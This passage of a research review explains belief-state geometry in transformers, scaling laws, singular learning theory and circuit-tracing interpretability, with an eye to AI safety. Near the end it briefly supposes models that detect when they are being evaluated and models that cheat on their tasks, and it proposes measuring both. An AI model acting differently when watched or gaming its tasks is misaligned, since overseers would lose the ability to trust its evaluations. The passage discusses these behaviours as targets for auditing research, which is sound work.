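If the next symbol is 0, the same calculation gives 0.148 for A and 0.208 for B, which normalize to a probability of 0.42 for A. After the possible switch, this becomes 0.43. If the observer had seen 0 first and then 1, the probability would have been 0.57. The belief state therefore depends on the order of the symbols as well as the number of 1s.

For any number of hidden states, the update is

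*η*′ = *ηT*ₓ / (sum of the entries of *ηT*ₓ),

where *η* is the row of probabilities before symbol *x* arrives, and *T*ₓ is a table giving, for each pair of states, the probability that the process emits *x* while moving from one to the other.

### Why the beliefs form a fractal

With two hidden states, a belief is a point on a line segment, and each end represents certainty about one state. With three, it is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state.

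Researchers often use a three-state process called Mess3. At each step, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the letter that matches its new state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, or either of the other letters with probability 0.075 each. An observer who considers the three states equally likely and then sees an A should assign state 1 a probability of 85%. A second A raises this to 97%. If the second letter is B instead, the probabilities become 36%, 59% and 5% for states 1, 2 and 3.

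The fractal comes from applying the belief updates repeatedly. Applying the update for the letter A to every point in the triangle produces a smaller triangle with corners at (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and (0.374, 0.033, 0.593). The updates for B and C produce triangles of the same shape near the other two corners. None of the three covers the middle of the large triangle, so the observer's belief can't be there after seeing any letter. The next update shrinks this whole picture, including the hole, into each of the three smaller triangles, which makes nine, and the update after that makes 27. The smaller triangles overlap, so the pattern is less tidy than the Sierpinski triangle, but it has detail at every scale.

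The prediction is surprising because a network that predicts well should contain a more complicated structure than the process it learned from. The process generates the letters with only three hidden states, but predicting them perfectly requires infinitely many belief states.

### The 2024 experiment

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer with four layers on short sequences from Mess3. Its only task was to predict the next letter, and nothing in the training mentioned hidden states. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, and in this network it had 64 numbers at each position. For every possible input of up to ten letters, the researchers recorded these activations, *a*, and calculated the correct belief, *b*. They then used linear regression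 to find the best fit of the form

*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*,

where *W* is a table of 3 × 64 numbers and *c* has three more. With only 195 adjustable numbers and 59,049 possible ten-letter sequences, the regression could not draw a fractal that was not already in the activations.

The fitted points reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical error in one of the probabilities was 0.02 or less. The pattern was blurred early in training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved. When the researchers fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, the error was about the same. When they randomly reassigned the correct beliefs to different inputs, the regression placed every point near the center of the triangle.

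Two results would have counted against the prediction: the network predicting well although no linear map recovered the beliefs, or the map working equally well with the shuffled beliefs. The prediction could have failed, because the theory implies that the information must be somewhere in the network but not that a linear map can recover it. Someone at a related hackathon chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted one of the study's processes perfectly, but no linear map could recover the beliefs from it.

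The fractal picture is weaker evidence than it looks, however. In Mess3, if the belief in state 1 is *p*, the probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 + 0.659*p*, and the same formula relates each of the other two letters to its own state. The correct next-letter probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal, and a network has to compute those probabilities anyway to predict well.

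Shai and colleagues dealt with this by testing a second process, in which two random digits are followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows that a group of three has just begun gives even odds for the second digit, whether the first was 0 or 1. These two beliefs must still stay distinct, because the third digit depends on the first. This process has five hidden states and 36 belief states. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95 (*R*² is the share of the variation that a fit explains), but matched those between next-digit predictions with an *R*² of only 0.31. This is better evidence than the first process gave that the network represents beliefs about more than the next symbol.

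The geometry of the 36 beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers; no single layer contained it. They had a good explanation for its absence from the last layer, which needs to keep only what matters for predicting the next digit. But a theory that allows the geometry to be in any layer or spread over all of them is easier to confirm than one that specifies where it should be. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) worked on this gap. A transformer processes earlier tokens in parallel, so it can't update a belief one token at a time, and the paper uses the theory to explain how it builds up the beliefs under that constraint.

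### How much a good fit proves

A linear map can recover beliefs even from an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and recovered the correct beliefs with an *R*² between 0.78 and 0.93. But the same method did about as well on an untrained transformer, and a map given only the last four symbols did as well or better. A belief depends mostly on recent symbols, and activations retain some information about those symbols even when the weights are random.

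This means that a high *R*² shows little without a comparison to an untrained network. It doesn't overturn the 2024 result, since the error there fell during training. Experiments that change the activations are more informative. When X replaced an activation with one from another sequence, the network's prediction changed more if the two activations came from different inferred states, as expected if the network uses those states. The difference was large when the symbols revealed a lot about the hidden state and almost disappeared when they revealed little.

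### Networks that separate the world into parts

Shai, a former experimental neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, founded the research organization Simplex to develop this approach. Their largest problem is that the number of dimensions needed to represent a belief grows exponentially with the number of parts in a process. If a process consists of five independent parts with three hidden states each, it has 3⁵ = 243 combined states, and a belief about all of them takes 242 dimensions. Tracking each part separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

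Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer tracks the parts of a process separately or tracks their combinations. Each token stood for one combination of the outputs of five parts, but the network received only an arbitrary number from 0 to 431. The theory implied that its activations would occupy 10 dimensions if it tracked the parts separately and 135 if it tracked their combinations. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The network also represented the parts in nearly perpendicular directions. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the parts separately no longer gave the best predictions. The networks still began with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training.

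The match is impressive, but some of it has a simpler explanation. When the parts are independent, the logarithm of a token's probability is a sum with one term for each part, and a transformer's last layer computes its outputs by adding such terms. That alone would favor a separate set of directions for each part, whether or not the network represents beliefs about the distant future.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to agents that respond to one another. They proved that an observer who sees everything the agents do can track each one separately without losing any information, as long as the initial beliefs about them are independent. In one experiment, up to five agents passed messages around a circle. A joint belief about five agents would take 59,048 dimensions, compared with 40 for separate beliefs. With three or more agents, the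 number of dimensions the trained networks used was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs.

The researchers also replaced a network's belief about one agent with the belief a different sequence would have produced. The network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the prediction Bayes' rule gives for the edited belief. This is stronger evidence than a good linear fit, which X had found even in untrained networks. The edits did not work for some of the processes they tried.

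The theory's most distinctive prediction is that hiding part of the data can make a network's internal representation more complicated. When an observer can't see what one agent does, guesses about that agent affect guesses about the other, so the observer has to track combinations of possibilities for the two agents. For the process tested, the required number of dimensions rises from 8 to about 22. Trained networks used an average of 16 dimensions with full data and 27 with one agent's actions hidden, and hiding the actions increased the number in all ten paired comparisons. The networks used more dimensions than predicted in both cases, but the theory correctly predicted the increase, which few people would have guessed without it.

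### Models trained on natural text

All the networks above learned from artificial data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, with no explanation. Most of these processes were new, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

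The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then leveled off. A linear map from the activations after that point recovered the correct beliefs with an *R*² that peaked between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. The map recovered more than the next-letter probabilities would explain for the processes where the theory implies a difference. It recovered no more than that for Mess3, where the theory implies no difference. Replacing the belief in the activations with an unrelated one made the models' predictions much worse, while writing in the correct belief did little harm.

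This is a large step from toy networks, but Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, so the result does not show how often such beliefs form. The models also predicted less accurately than the recovered beliefs would allow. The main model typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. The inputs were also long strings of Fs, Qs and Vs, not natural text.

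*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) proposes a way to generate text that reads naturally but depends on a hidden variable whose behavior the researcher chooses, so the correct beliefs are still known.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Google's Gemma 2 9B, using ordinary text. Nobody knows which hidden states to look for in such text, so Levinson searched for groups of features whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. He then tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Of 13 promising groups, 5 passed at least one version of this test, and none of 3 randomly assembled groups did.

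That comparison is too small to be conclusive. If passing were unrelated to whether a group was real, there would still be about a 29% chance that all three random groups failed. Steering the model along the shapes also worked about as well for the random groups as for most of the real ones. The most promising group seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, but one of its three corners had no clear meaning. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. No study described here has shown that a language model represents the correct belief state while reading ordinary text, and nobody can yet calculate what that belief state would be.

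### Does the complex-systems framing deserve the credit?

There is a strong case for attributing this work to complexity science. Crutchfield presents causal states as the answer to how a complex system is organized, and researchers could not have predicted the fractal in the 2024 experiment without the theory. Mahalingam (2025) interviewed Simplex's founders in *Understanding intelligence*, subtitled "Simplex views on complex systems". In the interview, Shai asked what it would mean to understand interacting parts whose collective activity produces intelligent behavior, which is a complex-systems question by almost any definition.

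Computational mechanics can also be classed as physics. Riechers called it a part of physics in the same interview, and Filan (2024), in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, introduced it as a sub-field of physics. Crutchfield writes that it parallels basic physics. Like singular learning theory, which applies geometry to how networks learn, the work also follows the style of physics research, starting from exact mathematics and testing it first on systems small enough to calculate. This fits the view of the commenter on the 2023 dialogue that complexity science is physics applied to unusual objects, so it would be artificial to insist that the work is only complexity science or only physics.

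It is more useful to distinguish complexity science from the framing that Hendrycks and Woodside proposed. Their maxims contributed nothing to this prediction, because no law about systems having their own goals or failing in unexpected ways implies a fractal, let alone its shape. The results on separate parts also count against their claim that taking a complex system apart distorts it, because these networks represent a complicated process as parts that researchers can read and change one at a time. Ehrlich and colleagues open their paper by saying that scientists usually model complex systems as modular components connected by feedback, which is nearly the opposite of Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 position.

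Ammann's version of the framing fits this work better, because she had said that the good work in the field applied its mathematical models to new subjects. Two authors of the 2024 paper list her program, PIBBSS, as an affiliation, and the paper appeared about five months after Habryka asked her where the wins were. People who held the complex-systems view therefore deserve some credit for supporting the work, but it is less clear that they prompted it. Riechers had studied prediction for years as a physicist, and he told Mahalingam that he turned to neural networks because they had begun to work so well that he worried about their effect on society.

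Other researchers have also built on the theory, which is close to the ratchet that Habryka wanted. Many of the studies above reused the same processes and linear map, and *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) extends the original Mess3 experiment to networks of different sizes.

### What alignment has gained so far

In a funding request, Simplex said it planned to stress-test the approach, create rigorous benchmarks for AI safety, and develop a science of AI cognitive abilities. The published experiments mostly stress-test the approach. None detects deception, a hidden goal or any other unsafe behavior in a model that people use. Ehrlich and colleagues hope that auditors will one day inspect and steer a model's components separately. But they proved that any process with two streams of data can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so finding such a description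 doesn't show that the model contains anything like two agents.

Ordinary language would have far more hidden states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a language model must compress its beliefs. The theory does not yet predict which information the model would keep. An auditor would need to know this, because the model might represent a rare but dangerous possibility poorly.

The most practical contribution so far is a set of test cases with known answers. Researchers usually can't check whether a tool for finding concepts inside networks has found the right ones, but with an artificial process they can. Levinson first tried his search on a toy network with five known parts and found all five, though the fit was only moderate (average *R*² of 0.61). Shai and colleagues also argue that sparse autoencoders are built on the wrong assumption that each concept has its own direction, perpendicular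 to the others if there is room. They argue that beliefs about one hidden variable instead share a small space in which similar predictions lie close together.

Existing methods would allow a test more relevant to safety. Whether a model is in an evaluation or in real use is a hidden variable with two states, much like the one in the machine that prints 0s and 1s. Researchers could plant that variable in natural-looking training text, calculate how confident a perfect reader would be about its state at each word, and compare this with the confidence they decode from the model's activations. If the two matched, and if editing the model's belief changed its behavior, computational mechanics would give auditors a calibrated measure of whether a model believes it is being evaluated, which they already try to detect.

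## A physics-style comparison: scaling laws and singular learning theory

The most precise predictions from computational mechanics were about small networks trained on artificial data. The biggest success of the physics-style program is about the largest language models and leaves out almost everything inside them.

### A formula for loss

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's loss, or how badly it predicts text, as a predictable function of just three quantities within a family of network designs: network size and the amounts of data and computation. Loss could easily have depended on hundreds of details of the network and its training.

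Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the limited size of the model, and the third is the extra loss from limited training.

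Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed computing budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. Under the formula, the best model size is proportional to the budget raised to the power *β*/(*α* + *β*), which is about one half because the two exponents are nearly equal. A developer with 100 times as much computation should therefore train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended that a developer with 10 times as much computation train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the difference partly to Kaplan's training schedule, which made short runs look less effective than they could have been.

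They then tested the two recommendations against each other. Gopher, a model from the same company, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The new law implied that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, would make better use of the same computing budget. Suppose, for illustration, that limited size added 0.05 to Gopher's loss and limited training data added 0.13, with both exponents equal to 1/3. Quartering the size multiplies the first number by 4^(1/3), or about 1.59, and quadrupling the text divides the second by the same factor. The total added loss falls from 0.18 to about 0.16.

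The researchers trained that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, more than 7 points above Gopher. The prediction was expensive to test and could have failed, and it beat a specific alternative that most developers were following. None of the predictions from the systems laws of 2022 comes close to meeting that standard.

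The physics-style program was only partly responsible for this work. Kaplan trained as a physicist, and physicists often look for power laws in a few variables. But Hestness and colleagues, engineers at Baidu, had already reported such laws in 2017.

### Where the laws stand in 2026

The law has survived several challenges, though with corrections. Hoffmann and colleagues had used three methods to estimate the best model size, and the third, which fitted the formula directly, gave a somewhat different answer from the others. For Gopher's budget, its estimate was only 40 billion parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that the published constants were rounded too coarsely. The stated uncertainty was also implausibly small, since it would have required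 more than 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. After the correction, the third method agreed with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the main advice holds up under various changes to the analysis.

Fitting the formula still involves some guesswork. The standard program starts from 4,500 combinations of the five constants and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the choice of starting points as entirely heuristic.

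The law also assumes that a model sees each piece of text only once. Developers often repeat data, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that repeated tokens bring diminishing returns, so later laws replace *D* with a smaller "effective" amount of data. According to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), when text is scarce, developers should use extra computation to repeat it rather than to train a larger model, until the benefit levels off. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

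Nobody knows why loss follows a power law. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, including the structure of the data and how networks pack features together, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents in advance. In this respect, scaling laws are like Kepler's laws of planetary motion before Newton explained them.

### Loss is not safety

Scaling laws predict loss, not whether a model is safe. Suppose two models make identical predictions except on one token in a million, where their losses differ by 5. Their average losses differ by only 0.000005, which is too small for any scaling law to predict, but those tokens could be the ones where one model helps with an attack. A law fitted to pretraining loss also does not cover the changes developers make during fine-tuning.

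*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes loss as an imperfect proxy for performance even on ordinary tasks, and the emergent-abilities dispute is partly about how imperfect it is. A loss forecast can still help a safety team plan by giving a rough idea of how capable the next model will be. But it helps the people who build more capable models at least as much, and the Chinchilla scaling research itself produced a better model for the same training compute.

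### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and 13 colleagues think scaling laws are an early part of a much larger theory, which they call learning mechanics. They accept the complex-systems premise that a network's parts interact in nonlinear, hard-to-follow ways. But they draw a more hopeful conclusion than Hendrycks and Woodside did, because researchers know the exact equations that govern training and can record every weight at every step. Few scientists who study complex systems have either advantage. A theory of totals and averages might therefore succeed.

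Their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and networks that become simpler to analyze as their width goes to infinity. They also describe a regularity called the edge of stability. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *s*, the loss is *sw*²/2 and its slope is *sw*, so a training step of size *η* moves the weight from *w* to (1 − *ηs*)*w*. If *s* is greater than 2/*η*, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and the weight swings out of the valley. When a network trains on its whole dataset at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/*η* and stays there. With a step size of 0.01, it should level off near 200. Other researchers have since explained that the swings themselves push the network toward flatter regions.

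This prediction is clear and anyone can check it, but Simon and colleagues don't exaggerate the program's progress. They acknowledge that most averages follow no simple law and that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning practice. Some critics point out that decades of effort have not produced a theory, and Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent and unusually easy to measure. Others think language models are too complicated. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories are already useful, for example in choosing training settings for a large model by tuning a small one. Both replies are reasonable, but the second is stronger because it cites a method developers use.

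They have less to offer on safety. They argue that regulators need a clear description of what they regulate, and that a theory of training could tell interpretability researchers when their assumptions hold, but these are hopes for the theory rather than results. They mention singular learning theory as an attempt to reach the same goal with different tools. Its supporters have tried harder than most theorists to apply their work to alignment.

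### Many settings, one function

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. The settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−1, −6) all multiply the input by 6, so they can't be distinguished using any data. If the correct output is always zero, *a* or *b* must be zero, and the solutions form two crossing lines. Large networks have many more such redundancies. Swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the network's output, and neither does changing the incoming connections of a neuron whose output is unused.

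Much of classical statistics assumes that different settings give different predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models where this assumption fails. The theory uses algebraic geometry to study places such as the point where the two lines cross, and its main quantity is the learning coefficient, *λ*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a local version that applies to a single solution a network has found.

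*V*(*ε*) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within *ε* of the solution's. As *ε* gets small, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε* raised to the power *λ*, though some solutions also need a logarithmic factor. For two weights with the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂², the settings within *ε* form a disc of area π*ε*, so *λ* = 1 and halving *ε* halves the area. For the loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, *λ* is 1/4, and halving *ε* removes only about 16% of the area.

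A low *λ* means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, so the solution is simple in the sense that its weights don't need to be precise. Lau and colleagues describe *λ* as the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution when the permitted error is halved. In an ordinary model with *d* parameters and no redundancy, *λ* is *d*/2. It can be far lower in a neural network, which might explain how a network with millions of parameters can behave like a much simpler model.

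### When the complex solution wins

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After *n* samples, the probability of a group of settings around a solution is proportional to *e*^(−*F*), where *F* is the free energy. Watanabe proved that for large *n*

*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*,

where *L* is the solution's loss and log is the natural logarithm. The solution with the lowest free energy wins. The first term penalizes poor predictions and the second penalizes complexity. The first grows faster, so a learner with little data favors simple solutions and one with a lot of data favors accurate ones.

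Suppose that a complex solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one but a *λ* that is 10 higher. The complex solution wins once 0.001*n* exceeds 10 log *n*:

| Samples | Gain from lower loss | Cost of complexity | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | Simple |
| 50,000 | 50 | 108 | Simple |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | About equal |
| 200,000 | 200 | 122 | Complex |

The switch is fast. At about 111,600 samples the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of the simple solution, and at about 121,700 they are 100 to 1 against it. The learner's behavior changes even though both solutions stay the same. If real training works in a similar way, a model could suddenly acquire a new behavior without any sudden change in the data.

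*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) works through a concrete example, a small network that must represent six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five of them as the corners of a pentagon, with a loss of 0.069 and a *λ* of 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.048 and a *λ* of 8.5. The hexagon fixes three more parameters, and each adds one half to *λ*.

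### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians know the exact value of *λ* for only a few kinds of model. Lau and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Take many small random steps. Each step includes a push toward lower loss and a pull back toward the starting point, and the researcher chooses the strength of the pull.
3. Average the loss over the weights visited and subtract the loss at the start.
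4. Multiply the difference by *n*/log *n*.

With a million samples, *n*/log *n* is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss gives a *λ* of about 72. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies the same kind of estimate to separate parts of a network, such as the attention heads that a transformer uses to draw information from earlier tokens.

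Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known, and found that its estimates were accurate. In an image classifier, training choices that usually help a network generalize, such as a larger step size or smaller batches, led to a lower *λ* and better accuracy on new images. The training loss had fallen to zero in most of these runs, so comparing losses couldn't have shown the difference.

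### Stages of development in small transformers

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. The best-known example is *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), in which Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated *λ* throughout the training of two small transformers. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the *λ* curve briefly leveled off, then looked for changes in the network that matched the stages.

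The larger network had about 3 million parameters and learned from ordinary text:

- In the first 900 steps, it learned which tokens tend to follow which.
- Up to step 6,500, it learned common short phrases and began to use the position of each token.
- Up to step 8,500, it formed attention heads that look at the previous token.
- Up to step 17,000, it formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The network became noticeably better at learning from its context.

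The researchers found no significant change in the fifth and last stage. The other network, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its context. It did not use the examples at first, then learned to, and later became worse at handling unusually large inputs even as it improved on typical ones. Its fifth stage also showed no notable change. Repeating the training from different random starting points gave similar divisions into stages.

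The method is useful because it can indicate that something has changed before anyone knows what to look for. In the smaller network, standard measures of curvature did not show the same clear boundaries. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for matching changes after they had drawn the boundaries, and when a network is learning quickly, some measurement is likely to change in any long interval. Comparing the results with boundaries drawn at random would show whether the matches are closer than chance would produce. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link.

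In both networks, *λ* fell during some stages, whereas in the standard account of how a Bayesian learner moves from simple to complex solutions, *λ* only rises. The free energy formula allows such falls, because lowering *λ* at constant loss also lowers the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem. The theory therefore gave them a useful quantity to measure but did not predict which stages would occur or when.

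To explain why they looked, they cite the biologist Conrad Waddington and the mathematician René Thom, who studied how smooth changes in a system can produce distinct stages of development. Complexity scientists often draw on the same tradition.

### Larger models, data and alignment

Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues founded Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had confirmed key predictions of the theory and extended its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. For 2025, it planned to focus on techniques that could affect the safety of current and future frontier models.

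Singular learning theory is linked to alignment through training data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI* introduces the core premise that the data determine the shape of the loss landscape, which guides how the network develops. If researchers understood both steps, they could choose data that lead to the structure they want. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compared today's AI with early steam engines, which people built long before they understood them well enough to prevent disasters. The analogy is fair, but boilers also became safer because of inspections and building standards, which relied on more than theory.

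Two recent lines of work are closer to practical use. One extends influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if a training example counted for more or less. An auditor could use them to find the training texts that contributed to an unwanted behavior. The other concerns reinforcement learning. In a January 2026 paper listed in Timaeus' *Latest News*, Elliott and colleagues look for stages in this kind of training through the geometry of regret, the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally.

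In June 2026, former members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the founders of Timaeus launched a larger nonprofit, now called Resolution. They write that singular learning theory "might give us the knobs" but not the settings, meaning it could show when to intervene in training but not what behavior to aim for. They hope that scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, will provide the rest. They concede that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier.

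Resolution has $108 million to spend and may receive another $52 million, depending on hiring and how much computation it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* puts its staff at nearly 30. The grant shows that a major funder expects results from theory, but it isn't evidence that theory has produced them.

### Objections and replies

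In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize to new data. He described a model with 15 parameters that learns fourth-degree polynomials. It has more parameters than it needs and satisfies the theory's assumptions, so the same theorems apply to it as to a neural network. Skalse concluded that those theorems can't explain what makes neural networks special. One reader questioned which of the model's functions the theory would treat as simple. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* replied that the theory addresses a different question from the one most people in deep learning ask, and that Skalse's complaint would have been less surprising if this gap had been stated clearly. On this view the mathematics still holds, but the theory loses much of its appeal.

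Bayesian learning also differs from the way networks train. A Bayesian learner weighs all possible settings at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path downhill and may never reach the setting with the lowest free energy. The formula describes what happens as the number of samples grows, but Hoogland and colleagues observed stages over training steps, and they call the connection an analogy. The work on pentagons and hexagons is encouraging because it found sudden switches between solutions under both kinds of learning, but the network was tiny.

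The formula is also exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity. Dmitry Vaintrob argued in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that its errors could be very large for networks with many parameters and realistic amounts of data. In the example above, an omitted term of 50 in the formula for the complex solution would delay the switch from about 117,000 samples to about 170,000.

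The estimates of *λ* also depend on the sampler. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the random steps wander into other solutions if the pull toward the starting point is too weak, and explore too little if it is too strong. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates with a fairly strong pull. Lau and colleagues' accurate results came from linear networks, which are much simpler than language models, and they recommend only relative comparisons for networks whose true value is unknown. Relative comparisons are enough to follow one model through training, but not to set a safety threshold for *λ* or to compare models with different designs. Running the method on billions of parameters shows that it is feasible at that scale, but doesn't show that its estimates are accurate.

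Some of the vocabulary is also loose. A commenter on the post announcing Timaeus asked researchers to specify whether "phase transition" means an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise. Only the more precise meaning gives a reason to expect the theory to apply.

### Clearer, but not yet more useful for alignment

The physics-style program does better than the complex-systems framing on prediction and method. Scaling laws and the edge of stability give numbers that others can check. Besiroglu's group, for example, found and corrected an error in another group's fit by using its published plots. Singular learning theory falls between scaling laws and the complex-systems framing, since it supplies a well-defined quantity and a reusable way to estimate it, but its predictions about real training are mostly qualitative.

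So far, none of this has made the program's outputs more useful for alignment. The program predicts only loss and curvature well, and a developer who knew both exactly would still not know whether a model was deceptive. Representation engineering has weaker theory behind it, but its methods have already helped companies test and monitor the models they deploy.

The gap might narrow if researchers applied the same approach to quantities that matter for safety. They could measure how often models of several sizes cheat on their tasks, fit a curve and publish a forecast for a larger model before anyone trains it. The forecast might fail, because cheating may depend more on the details of training than on size. Even so, the failure would show that safety teams can't rely on small models to predict how large ones will behave.

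## A biology-style comparison: tracing circuits and auditing models

Researchers in the biology-style program study the parts of a particular trained network, which scaling laws leave out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write that living organisms are complex systems shaped by evolution, and that language models are similar because a simple training procedure has given them intricate mechanisms. Hendrycks and Woodside would accept that premise, but they had said that taking a complex system apart could not explain it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compare their tools to a microscope and expect to learn a lot by taking the model apart.

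### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate these concepts again. Researchers build and use one as follows:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. Each recording is a vector *x*.
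2. The autoencoder computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each of many thousands of features. Strengths are never negative, and most are zero.
3. It rebuilds the activations as *x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *d*ᵢ is the direction belonging to feature *i* and *b* is a constant.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimize |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …). The first part penalizes errors in the copy, and the second penalizes heavy use of features.
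5. The researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas".

Suppose there are two activations and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the penalty is 7*λ* for the pair and 5*λ* for the single feature, so training favors the single feature.

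Neuroscience contributed an idea here as well as an analogy. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a similar preference for sparse descriptions to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. But accurately reproducing a model's activity from a set of features doesn't prove that the model itself computes with them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, point out that nobody has a list of a model's true features to check against, and they are not sure that one exists.

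### From Dallas to Austin

A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active at one layer, but it doesn't show how some features lead to others. For this, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, in six steps:

1. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, calls it a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the neurons will output. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
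2. They ran a prompt through the model and the substitute. Where the two differed, they added an error term to make up the difference. They copied the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, from the original model.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. With the attention patterns fixed, a contribution is the earlier feature's strength times a weight, so a feature with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.
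4. They removed the features and links that contributed little.
5. They grouped related features by hand.
6. They tested the resulting hypothesis on the original model by suppressing or adding features.

Their introductory example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorized this answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that lead the model to name a capital. These and the Texas features together promoted "Austin". A direct link also ran from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

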